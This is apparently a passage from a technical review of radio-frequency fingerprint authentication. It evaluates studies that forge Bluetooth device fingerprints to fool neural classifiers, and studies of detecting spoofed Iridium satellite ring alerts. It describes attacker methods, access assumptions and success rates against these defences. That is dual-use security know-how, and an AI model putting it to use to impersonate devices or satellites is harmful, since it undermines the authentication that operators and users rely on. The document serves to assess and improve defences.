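The larger perturbation also ruined the message. Its bit error rate was 14.63%, whereas Woolley (2022), in *The Bluetooth® Low Energy primer*, gives 0.1% as the highest rate permitted for packets of up to 37 bytes when engineers specify a receiver's sensitivity. A Bluetooth receiver checks every packet for errors and treats it as faulty if even one bit is wrong. If errors strike bits independently at rate $p$, a packet of $n$ bits arrives intact with probability

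$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a 37-byte packet, $n$ is 296. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 74% of these packets would arrive intact. At 14.63%, fewer than one in a hundred million trillion would. Some versions of Bluetooth can correct errors, but the one in this study cannot. The perturbation could make the classifier misidentify the device, but the attacker therefore could not use the false identity to deliver a command.

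The collusion attack's failure with limited access is the more informative result, because that attacker used the victim's own receiver and lacked only the classifier. The attack apparently tailors its forgeries to the particular network it trains against, so forgeries trained on a surrogate did not fool the victim's classifier. But the original study attacked a classifier that used a channel-resistant feature, while the retest attacked one that used raw samples, and the original study had already found that the attack did badly against raw samples.

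Albousayri and Hamdaoui did not retest plain replay, so their results don't show how much an attacker gains by estimating the flaws instead of retransmitting a recording with the same radio. Estimating the flaws does at least let the attacker send a new message.

### Does the forgery work for any message?

This freedom to choose the message is one of the study's main claims, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The classifier examined only the first 220 samples of each packet, or just under 37 bits at six samples per bit. A Bluetooth packet of this type opens with an 8-bit preamble and a 32-bit address, so those samples ended before the message began. An attacker could therefore have changed the message without changing the classifier's input.

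In one test, the researchers split the window in two, estimated the target's flaws from the first half, and had the victim classifier examine only the second half, which the attacker had not used. Success fell by an average of 8.5% to 13.7%. The estimated flaws thus carry over from one part of a packet to another, though both parts belong to the packet's opening.

The researchers also compared rebuilt signals with the original recordings. Signals rebuilt from their estimates stayed close to the recordings over longer stretches of the packet, while signals built with simpler estimates of the carrier frequency offset drifted away. This is further evidence that the attack could plausibly succeed with arbitrary messages, but a direct test would need a victim classifier that examines the message itself.

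### More devices, less success

The attack became less reliable as the number of enrolled devices grew. The researchers tested an attacker with no access against systems with 6, 12, 18, 24 and 31 devices. With 31 devices, the two variants succeeded 39.6% and 50.3% of the time. Both rates are at least 12 times the 3.2% expected by chance, but far below 97%.

For the smaller systems, the researchers averaged over 30 random selections of boards, so one unusual selection would have had little effect. The lowest figures come from the system that used all 31 boards, so they describe a single group of devices.

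Albousayri and Hamdaoui attribute the decline to overlap between fingerprints. The more devices a system enrols, the more likely two of them are to have similar flaws, and a slightly inaccurate forgery of one will then be classified as the other. Overlap is also common outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Physical-Layer BLE Location Tracking Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Givehchian, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2022) reports that only about half of 647 Bluetooth devices recorded in public use had a unique fingerprint.

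This gives a defender little reassurance, because overlap also makes genuine devices harder to recognise. *Bluetooth Fingerprint Identification Under Domain Shift Through Transient Phase Derivative* (Albousayri, Hamdaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 31 boards of the same model, in which accuracy on genuine signals fell each time the number of devices increased.

The 2025 results also give a rough idea of why forgeries failed. A network that examined the raw signal at the start of each packet was 98% accurate at the receiver that had supplied its training data and 81% accurate at a second receiver of the same model. A forger who perfectly copied what the second receiver recorded might therefore expect to succeed about 81% of the time. The actual rates of 40% to 50% suggest that inaccurate copying reduced the attacker's success more than the change of receiver did. The comparison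 is only approximate because the two experiments examined different lengths of signal.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui add that an attacker who does not care which enrolled device to impersonate could still easily enter a large system. In the closed-set systems they tested, any signal would pass as one of the enrolled devices.

### Sending the forgeries by radio

In the over-the-air tests, the attacker's radio transmitted the forged signals to the victim receiver in four settings. All four used a Bluetooth frequency that neither side had used in training.

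| Route from attacker to victim | Signal power relative to noise |
|---|---|
| Cable | about 6,300 times (38 dB) |
| 1.5 metres, clear view | about 400 times (26 dB) |
| 1.5 metres, large metal reflector in between | 22 to 40 times (13.5–16 dB) |
| 7 metres, many reflections | 8 to 20 times (9–13 dB) |

Success fell steadily as signal quality declined. Noise, distance and reflections all changed from one setting to the next, so the tests don't show which of them caused the drop. The refined variant did better than the simpler one against raw samples in every setting.

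The researchers also measured the distortion in the forged signals on their way to the classifier and adjusted the signals in advance to compensate. The distortion was mainly an extra carrier frequency offset of about 870 hertz. The correction raised success by up to 20% and brought it close to the direct injection results. Direct injection was therefore a fairly good guide to what this attack could do over a short distance if the attacker could make the correction.

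The victim's choice of network made little difference to the attack's success. The attacker always practised on the same convolutional network, and the study tested the attack against five convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a transformer. Some networks of a different design were slightly easier to fool than the one that matched the attacker's. The recurrent network was the hardest to fool, particularly when the signal was weak.

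A true copy of a radio fingerprint should produce this pattern. The UCLA attacker's signals failed the same test in 2020, and the LoRa perturbations transferred unevenly between networks. Forgeries that reproduce hardware flaws seem to depend much less on the peculiarities of any one network.

### The representation that resisted best

Operators can convert raw samples into another representation before giving them to a classifier, and the results depended heavily on which representation was used. Albousayri and Hamdaoui compared five. For each, they first measured how well the classifier recognised genuine devices when the location or frequency changed, then how often the refined no-access attack succeeded by direct injection.

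| Representation | Accuracy on genuine devices | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phase derivative | highest | lowest |
| Difference between the spectra of two halves of the signal | second | middling |
| Centralised logarithmic power spectrum | third | middling |
| Strength, phase and spectrum combined | in the bottom two | high |
| Raw samples | in the bottom two | highest |

The headline rate of over 97% thus comes from raw samples, which an operator already had good reason to avoid.

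The phase derivative measures how quickly the signal's phase changes. Let $f$ be the carrier frequency offset, $\phi(t)$ the phase that carries the data, including the marks the hardware leaves on it, and $\theta$ a constant shift that depends on the path to the receiver. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[2\pi f t + \phi(t) + \theta\right] = 2\pi f + \phi'(t).$$

The path's contribution, $\theta$, disappears, and the hardware's contributions remain. This works for a steady channel with one dominant path, but echoes alter the signal in ways a single constant can't describe.

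Albousayri and colleagues used this representation to identify 31 boards with about 99% accuracy, whichever of the two receivers recorded them. This consistency between receivers did not make forgery from the second receiver's recordings easier.

This may be partly because the attacker's surrogate used raw samples, so the refined attack targeted the wrong representation. The surrogate can't fully explain the result, though, because over the air the phase derivative also did best against the simpler variant, which uses no surrogate. The forged signals may lack some detail that the derivative brings out.

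The researchers did not design the attack with the phase derivative in mind. NIST warns that researchers in adversarial machine learning have often published defences after testing them against fairly weak attackers, and that stronger attackers later broke those defences. It recommends testing every defence against attackers who know about it and adapt. Nobody appears to have done this for the phase derivative, so the result shows that it resists this attack, but not that it resists imitation in general.

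The classifier also misidentifies genuine devices. When Albousayri and colleagues trained a network on signals sent by cable and tested it on signals sent by radio, accuracy with 31 boards fell to between 70% and 75%. In a test with 24 boards, the network misidentified board 20 as board 17 and board 5 as board 18, both with high confidence. An operator would probably have to include radio recordings in the training data, and the attack might then succeed more or less often than it did here.

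### How much access "no access" includes

The attacker indeed has no access to the victim's receiver or classifier, but the experiment gave the attacker several other advantages.

The first concerns the receivers, which were two software-defined radios of the same model. Measurements from different models can differ far more. Givehchian and colleagues sent packets from one iPhone to an expensive radio and a cheap one at the same time. The average carrier frequency offset was −4.78 kHz on the expensive radio and −8.07 kHz on the cheap one. Repeated readings on either radio varied by only about 0.1 kHz, so the 3.3 kHz gap came from the receivers. That gap is nearly four times the 870 Hz that Albousayri and Hamdaoui had to correct.

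Other flaws also vary between receivers. In their review, Zhang and colleagues cite simulations in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the receiver's I/Q imbalance changed between training and testing. Ma and colleagues trained LoRa classifiers on two receiver models, one of which was also used in the Bluetooth study. The classifiers that used raw samples did significantly worse on a third receiver model than those that used spectrograms. An attacker who doesn't know what receiver the victim owns might therefore do worse than the Bluetooth attacker. The Auckland study showed that even having the same receiver model as the victim doesn't guarantee success.

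The attacker also had excellent recordings of the enrolled devices. The attacker trained the estimating network on signals from all 31 boards, and the refined variant's surrogate needed labelled signals from every device the victim had enrolled. Some recordings came from radio transmissions at two metres, but others came through a cable, which an eavesdropper could not attach without getting hold of the device. The simpler variant needs no labels for the other devices, so an attacker could probably manage with less, though the study doesn't test how much less.

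Every board had also warmed up for six minutes before either side recorded it. For an earlier set of recordings from the same kind of boards and receivers, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2025, *Release Note*) used equal warm-up times so that the hardware flaws would not vary between the two receivers. Everyday devices are less steady. Givehchian and colleagues found that a phone's carrier frequency offset moved by about 2 kHz when its user put it in a pocket and by 7 kHz during a demanding game. An attacker who had recorded the phone on a table would copy an offset that no longer applied. A system strict enough to detect the difference would also reject the phone itself, so the operator would have to tolerate such changes or correct for temperature.

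A more basic doubt is whether an attacker without access to the victim receiver could correct for the distortion. Albousayri and Hamdaoui define the distortion as the combined effect of the attacker's transmitter, the channel and the victim receiver. Measuring it requires comparing the signal that left the attacker with the signal that the victim receiver recorded. They don't explain how such an attacker would make this comparison. If the 870 hertz figure came from the victim receiver's recordings, the corrected results belong under limited access.

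The victim's receiver distorts genuine and forged signals alike, so its distortion may matter less than the attacker's, but no experiment measures the two separately. Until one does, the uncorrected over-the-air results are the better evidence of what an attacker with no access can achieve.

Finally, the classifier was closed-set, so each forgery only had to resemble the target more than it resembled the other enrolled devices. A confidence threshold might not have helped much, since it stopped little in the 2025 laboratory study, but an open-set system could measure how far a signal lies from the target's enrolled fingerprint. The forgeries that failed when 31 devices were enrolled were inaccurate enough to be mistaken for another device with a similar fingerprint, and a distance check might have caught some of those that succeeded when only 12 were enrolled.

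## When the defender does not know the attacker's channel: the Iridium satellite study of 2026

In the earlier studies, it was mostly the attacker who lacked information. But defenders cannot know in advance where false signals will come from or what those signals will pass through on the way. In *IriSig-Spoof*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for Iridium, a network of 66 communication satellites in low orbit.

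### False alerts from a nearby transmitter

Iridium satellites broadcast ring alerts, short messages that notify users on the ground of incoming calls. Each alert also gives the satellite's number and position. The format is public, and nothing in an alert proves who sent it. *Watch This Space* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) points out that many older satellites lack cryptographic protection and that operators often cannot add it after launch.

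The attacker in this threat model knows the message format and can send valid alerts with any content. The attacker transmits from near the receiver, so an ordinary software-defined radio is strong enough. The attacker has not compromised the satellites or the receiver. The threat model doesn't specify whether the attacker knows anything about the classifier, but the attack doesn't use such knowledge, so it is black-box by NIST's definition.

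Guo and colleagues exclude attacks in which a false signal arrives at exactly the same time as a genuine alert and replaces it. The receiver therefore gets both the genuine and the false alerts.

### Why the channel can give an attacker away

A genuine alert comes from a satellite about 780 kilometres up and reaches the receiver mostly along one direct path, while a false one travels a few dozen metres, often past walls, cars and people. On terrestrial networks the channel mainly interferes with fingerprinting, but here it can itself be evidence of whether an alert is genuine.

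*SatPrint* (Oligeri, Sciancalepore and Sadighian, 2024) built a detector on this difference. The detector learned the normal fading of satellite signals, then distinguished them from ground transmissions with over 99% accuracy, both indoors and in a car park. However, the genuine signals came from an older collection made with a different antenna and amplifier, so the accuracy may be partly due to the difference in equipment.

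The researchers also set a separate threshold for each setting, using ground signals recorded there. They argue that this is practical because an operator knows whether the receiver is indoors or outdoors, still or moving. But the receiver stayed still in every test. The outdoor tests differed in whether the attacker was in view or driving around, which an operator would not know.

A satellite's motion provides another clue. If $r$ is the distance to the satellite, $f_c$ the carrier frequency and $c$ the speed of light, the motion shifts the received frequency by

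$$f_D = -\frac{f_c}{c}\,\frac{dr}{dt}.$$

This Doppler shift is positive while the satellite approaches and negative while it recedes, and for Iridium it can reach 36 kHz in either direction. But Lee, Tomasin and Jung (2026) warn in *Challenge-Response Authentication for LEO Satellite Channels* that an attacker can calculate the expected shift, because satellite orbits are public. They propose checking frequency, angle of arrival, power and round-trip delay together at random times, because the orbit determines all four. The angle probably adds the most security, since a ground transmitter can adjust its frequency and power but not the direction its signal comes from.

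Guo and colleagues' system uses a single antenna, which cannot measure direction, and the receiver software removes most of the frequency shift before storing a signal. That leaves the fading and the transmitter's hardware flaws as the main physical clues.

### Recognising satellites weeks later

The researchers recorded 5.17 million alerts from all 66 satellites over 32 days in June and July 2025, using a rooftop antenna in Xi'an, China. They trained a convolutional network on the first seven days and tested it on each of the other 25 without retraining.

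| Version of the system | Average accuracy on later days | Gap between best and worst day |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed signals | 90.81% | 1.86 points |
| Signals corrected for strength, frequency and phase | 97.75% | 0.41 points |
| Corrected signals, with artificial variation added in training | 95.12% | not given |

Random guessing would score 1.5%. The best version was also very stable, whereas the 2025 laboratory network confused two of its four devices after two hours.

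Other researchers have found Iridium satellites much harder to tell apart. Smailes and colleagues' SatIQ system compares a new signal with stored examples from the satellite it claims to come from. Its AUC for distinguishing satellites was 0.627 with one stored example and 0.698 with 16. *Fisher Information Limits of Satellite RF Fingerprint Identifiability for Authentication* (Dong and Akan, 2026) reports no more than 0.69 for trained classifiers on 24 Iridium satellites, but 0.934 for a test that weighted six hardware features by how well they separate satellites. The difference between AUC and accuracy is not enough to explain so wide a gap.

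The larger dataset may have helped Guo and colleagues, and so may the part of the message their network used. SatIQ uses only the header, whose bits are the same in every alert. Guo and colleagues' samples continue into the payload, which contains the satellite's number. They argue that the network cannot simply read the number, because coding and reordering mix its bits with others that change from message to message. A network might still learn a more complicated relationship between the mixed bits and the satellite, and they report no test on the header alone. Some of the 97.75% could therefore come from the message's content instead of the hardware.

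### Rejecting an unfamiliar radio

The researchers produced the false signals with one software-defined radio in eight arrangements: three in and around an office, three in an atrium, and two outdoors, at 25 and 50 metres from the receiver. This gave about 33,000 false alerts.

The open-set system was trained only on genuine signals. It rejected any signal whose features were too far from every enrolled satellite's average, using a threshold meant to accept 95% of genuine signals. Its AUC against the outdoor false alerts was 0.9715, which means that a randomly chosen false alert was farther from the enrolled satellites' averages than a randomly chosen genuine one about 97% of the time. At the chosen threshold, the system accepted 94.5% of genuine alerts and rejected 85.8% of false ones.

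False alarms are also a problem. The rooftop antenna collected about 160,000 alerts a day, so a 5.5% false alarm rate would mean nearly 9,000 false alarms daily. Lowering the rate to 1% would still leave about 1,600, and the system would then detect only 52% to 59% of forged alerts, depending on the setting. The lowest figure is for the transmitter 50 metres away outdoors, one of the more realistic attacks in the study.

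### How a detector can rank signals the wrong way round

The researchers also trained three detectors on both genuine and false signals. The first detector's false signals were sent across the office in clear view of the receiver. The second detector's training set also included false signals from a hidden transmitter in the office, and the third's added false signals from the corridor. All three detectors trained on the same total number of signals.

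The first two detectors were nearly perfect in the settings they were trained on. Their performance dropped sharply in unfamiliar settings, particularly outdoors or with the transmitter out of sight. Several AUC values fell below 0.5, the level of random guessing, which means the detector usually rated genuine signals as more suspicious than false ones.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector's suspicion score combines a hardware clue and a channel clue. On average, the scores of false and genuine signals then differ by

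$$\bar{s}_{\text{false}} - \bar{s}_{\text{genuine}} = u\,\Delta_{\text{hardware}} + v\,\Delta_{\text{channel}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between false and genuine signals on that clue, and $u$ and $v$ are the weights the detector has learned. The attacker's radio is always the same, so $\Delta_{\text{hardware}}$ stays fixed. If all the false training signals come from one place, $\Delta_{\text{channel}}$ hardly changes either, and nothing in the data shows that the channel clue is unreliable.

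Suppose, for illustration, that both weights are 1, the hardware difference is 1, and the channel difference is 4 because the attacker's signal is unusually clear. False signals then score 5 points higher than genuine ones. If the attacker moves behind a wall and the signal becomes unusually poor, the channel difference might fall to −4. False signals would then score 3 points lower than genuine ones, even though the hardware difference still correctly raises their score by 1.

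An operator could correct the reversed ranking by inverting it, but only if they knew which setting the attack was coming from.

The third detector did consistently well in the remaining settings, including the atrium and outdoors. This fits the model, since training on signals from varied places penalises a detector that relies too heavily on the channel. Correcting the signals' strength, frequency and phase did not fix the first two detectors. These corrections scale the signal and the noise together, so a clear signal would still look clear.

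The open-set system, which had never trained on a false signal, was much steadier, with an AUC between 0.967 and 0.971 in all eight settings. It had no false examples that could teach it a misleading rule about the attacker's surroundings. However, every false alert also carried the same satellite number, which no working satellite uses. If the network had partly learned to recognise satellites by their numbers, an unknown number would stand out in every setting. The first two detectors evidently did not rely on the number, or they would have worked in every setting too.

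### A foreign radio is not a forged fingerprint

The study's main limit is that the attacker forged only the message. The false alerts carried the attacking radio's own fingerprint, so the results show how well a system detects a foreign transmitter, but little about how well it detects one that imitates a satellite's hardware. Guo and colleagues chose an unassigned satellite number to avoid impersonating a real satellite over the air. A real attacker would claim an assigned number, because a receiver with a list of the 66 satellites could reject any other.

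The system also accepted any signal that resembled one of the 66 satellites, without checking whether it matched the claimed satellite. Adding that check would probably stop some of the false alerts that got through. All the false signals came from one radio, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not hold for other attacking hardware, receivers or sites.

SatIQ's replay test gives clearer evidence about hardware. Smailes and colleagues recorded genuine alerts and replayed them into the system through a cable. The recordings already contained the effects of the satellite's channel, and the cable added little, so the attacker's radio was the main difference left to detect. With 32 stored examples for comparison, the AUC was 0.946. A threshold that accepted 90% of genuine messages also accepted 15% of replayed ones. A later version, described in *SatIQ* (2025), used 10.29 million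 messages and raised the AUC to 0.960.

SatIQ was thus far better at detecting a replay than at telling satellites apart. The contrast is even greater in *OrbID* (2025), a study of the Orbcomm satellites, where the AUC was 0.98 for detecting replays but only 0.53 for distinguishing satellites. Dong and Akan offer an explanation for the second figure. I/Q imbalance turns a signal $x$ into

$$K_1 x + K_2 x^*,$$

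where $K_1$ and $K_2$ describe the flaw and $x^*$ is the signal's mirror image. Orbcomm uses a binary modulation. In the simplest binary case $x$ is a real number, so $x^* = x$ and the result is $(K_1 + K_2)x$. The receiver cannot distinguish this from an ordinary change in strength and phase along the path, so the flaw no longer helps to identify the satellite.

Satellites in one network have nearly identical hardware, whereas an attacker's radio is a different product. A system can therefore detect foreign radios well without being able to recognise individual satellites. Such a system is a weak defence against a forger, who may only need to make the attacking radio look like a satellite of the right type.

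*SATversary* tested an attack on SatIQ in which the attacker altered replayed messages before transmission to cancel the marks of the attacking radio. Equipment between the two radios simulated the channel. In a clean channel, the alteration lowered SatIQ's AUC from 0.789 to 0.648. In the worst channel, with many reflections and no direct path, the AUC fell only from 0.789 to 0.788. An unpredictable channel can protect the defender because the attacker has trouble correcting for it.

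The same study trained a detector on such attacks. Its equal error rate was 0.4% against replays from other radios of the model used in training. The rate rose to 15.9% against SatIQ's original replay recordings, which were made with a radio model absent from the training data. That is about twice SatIQ's own rate of 7.7%. Detectors can therefore overfit to one type of attacking hardware, much as Guo and colleagues' detectors did to one room.

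### Attacks from the air

Oligeri and colleagues assumed that an attacker without satellites would have to transmit from the ground. But a drone can transmit from above, along a path with fewer obstacles and reflections, so its channel should look more like a satellite's.

In *Detection of Aerial Spoofing Attacks to LEO Satellite Systems via Deep Learning*, Wigchert, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2024) sent false Iridium messages from a software-defined radio on a drone flying at different altitudes and in different patterns. They trained their detector only on genuine signals, so it needed no examples of the attacker's channel in advance. It reliably detected attacks from different altitudes, whereas competing methods failed.

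Guo and colleagues placed their highest transmitter on an atrium balcony, so their results do not show whether training a detector in several rooms would prepare it for a drone.
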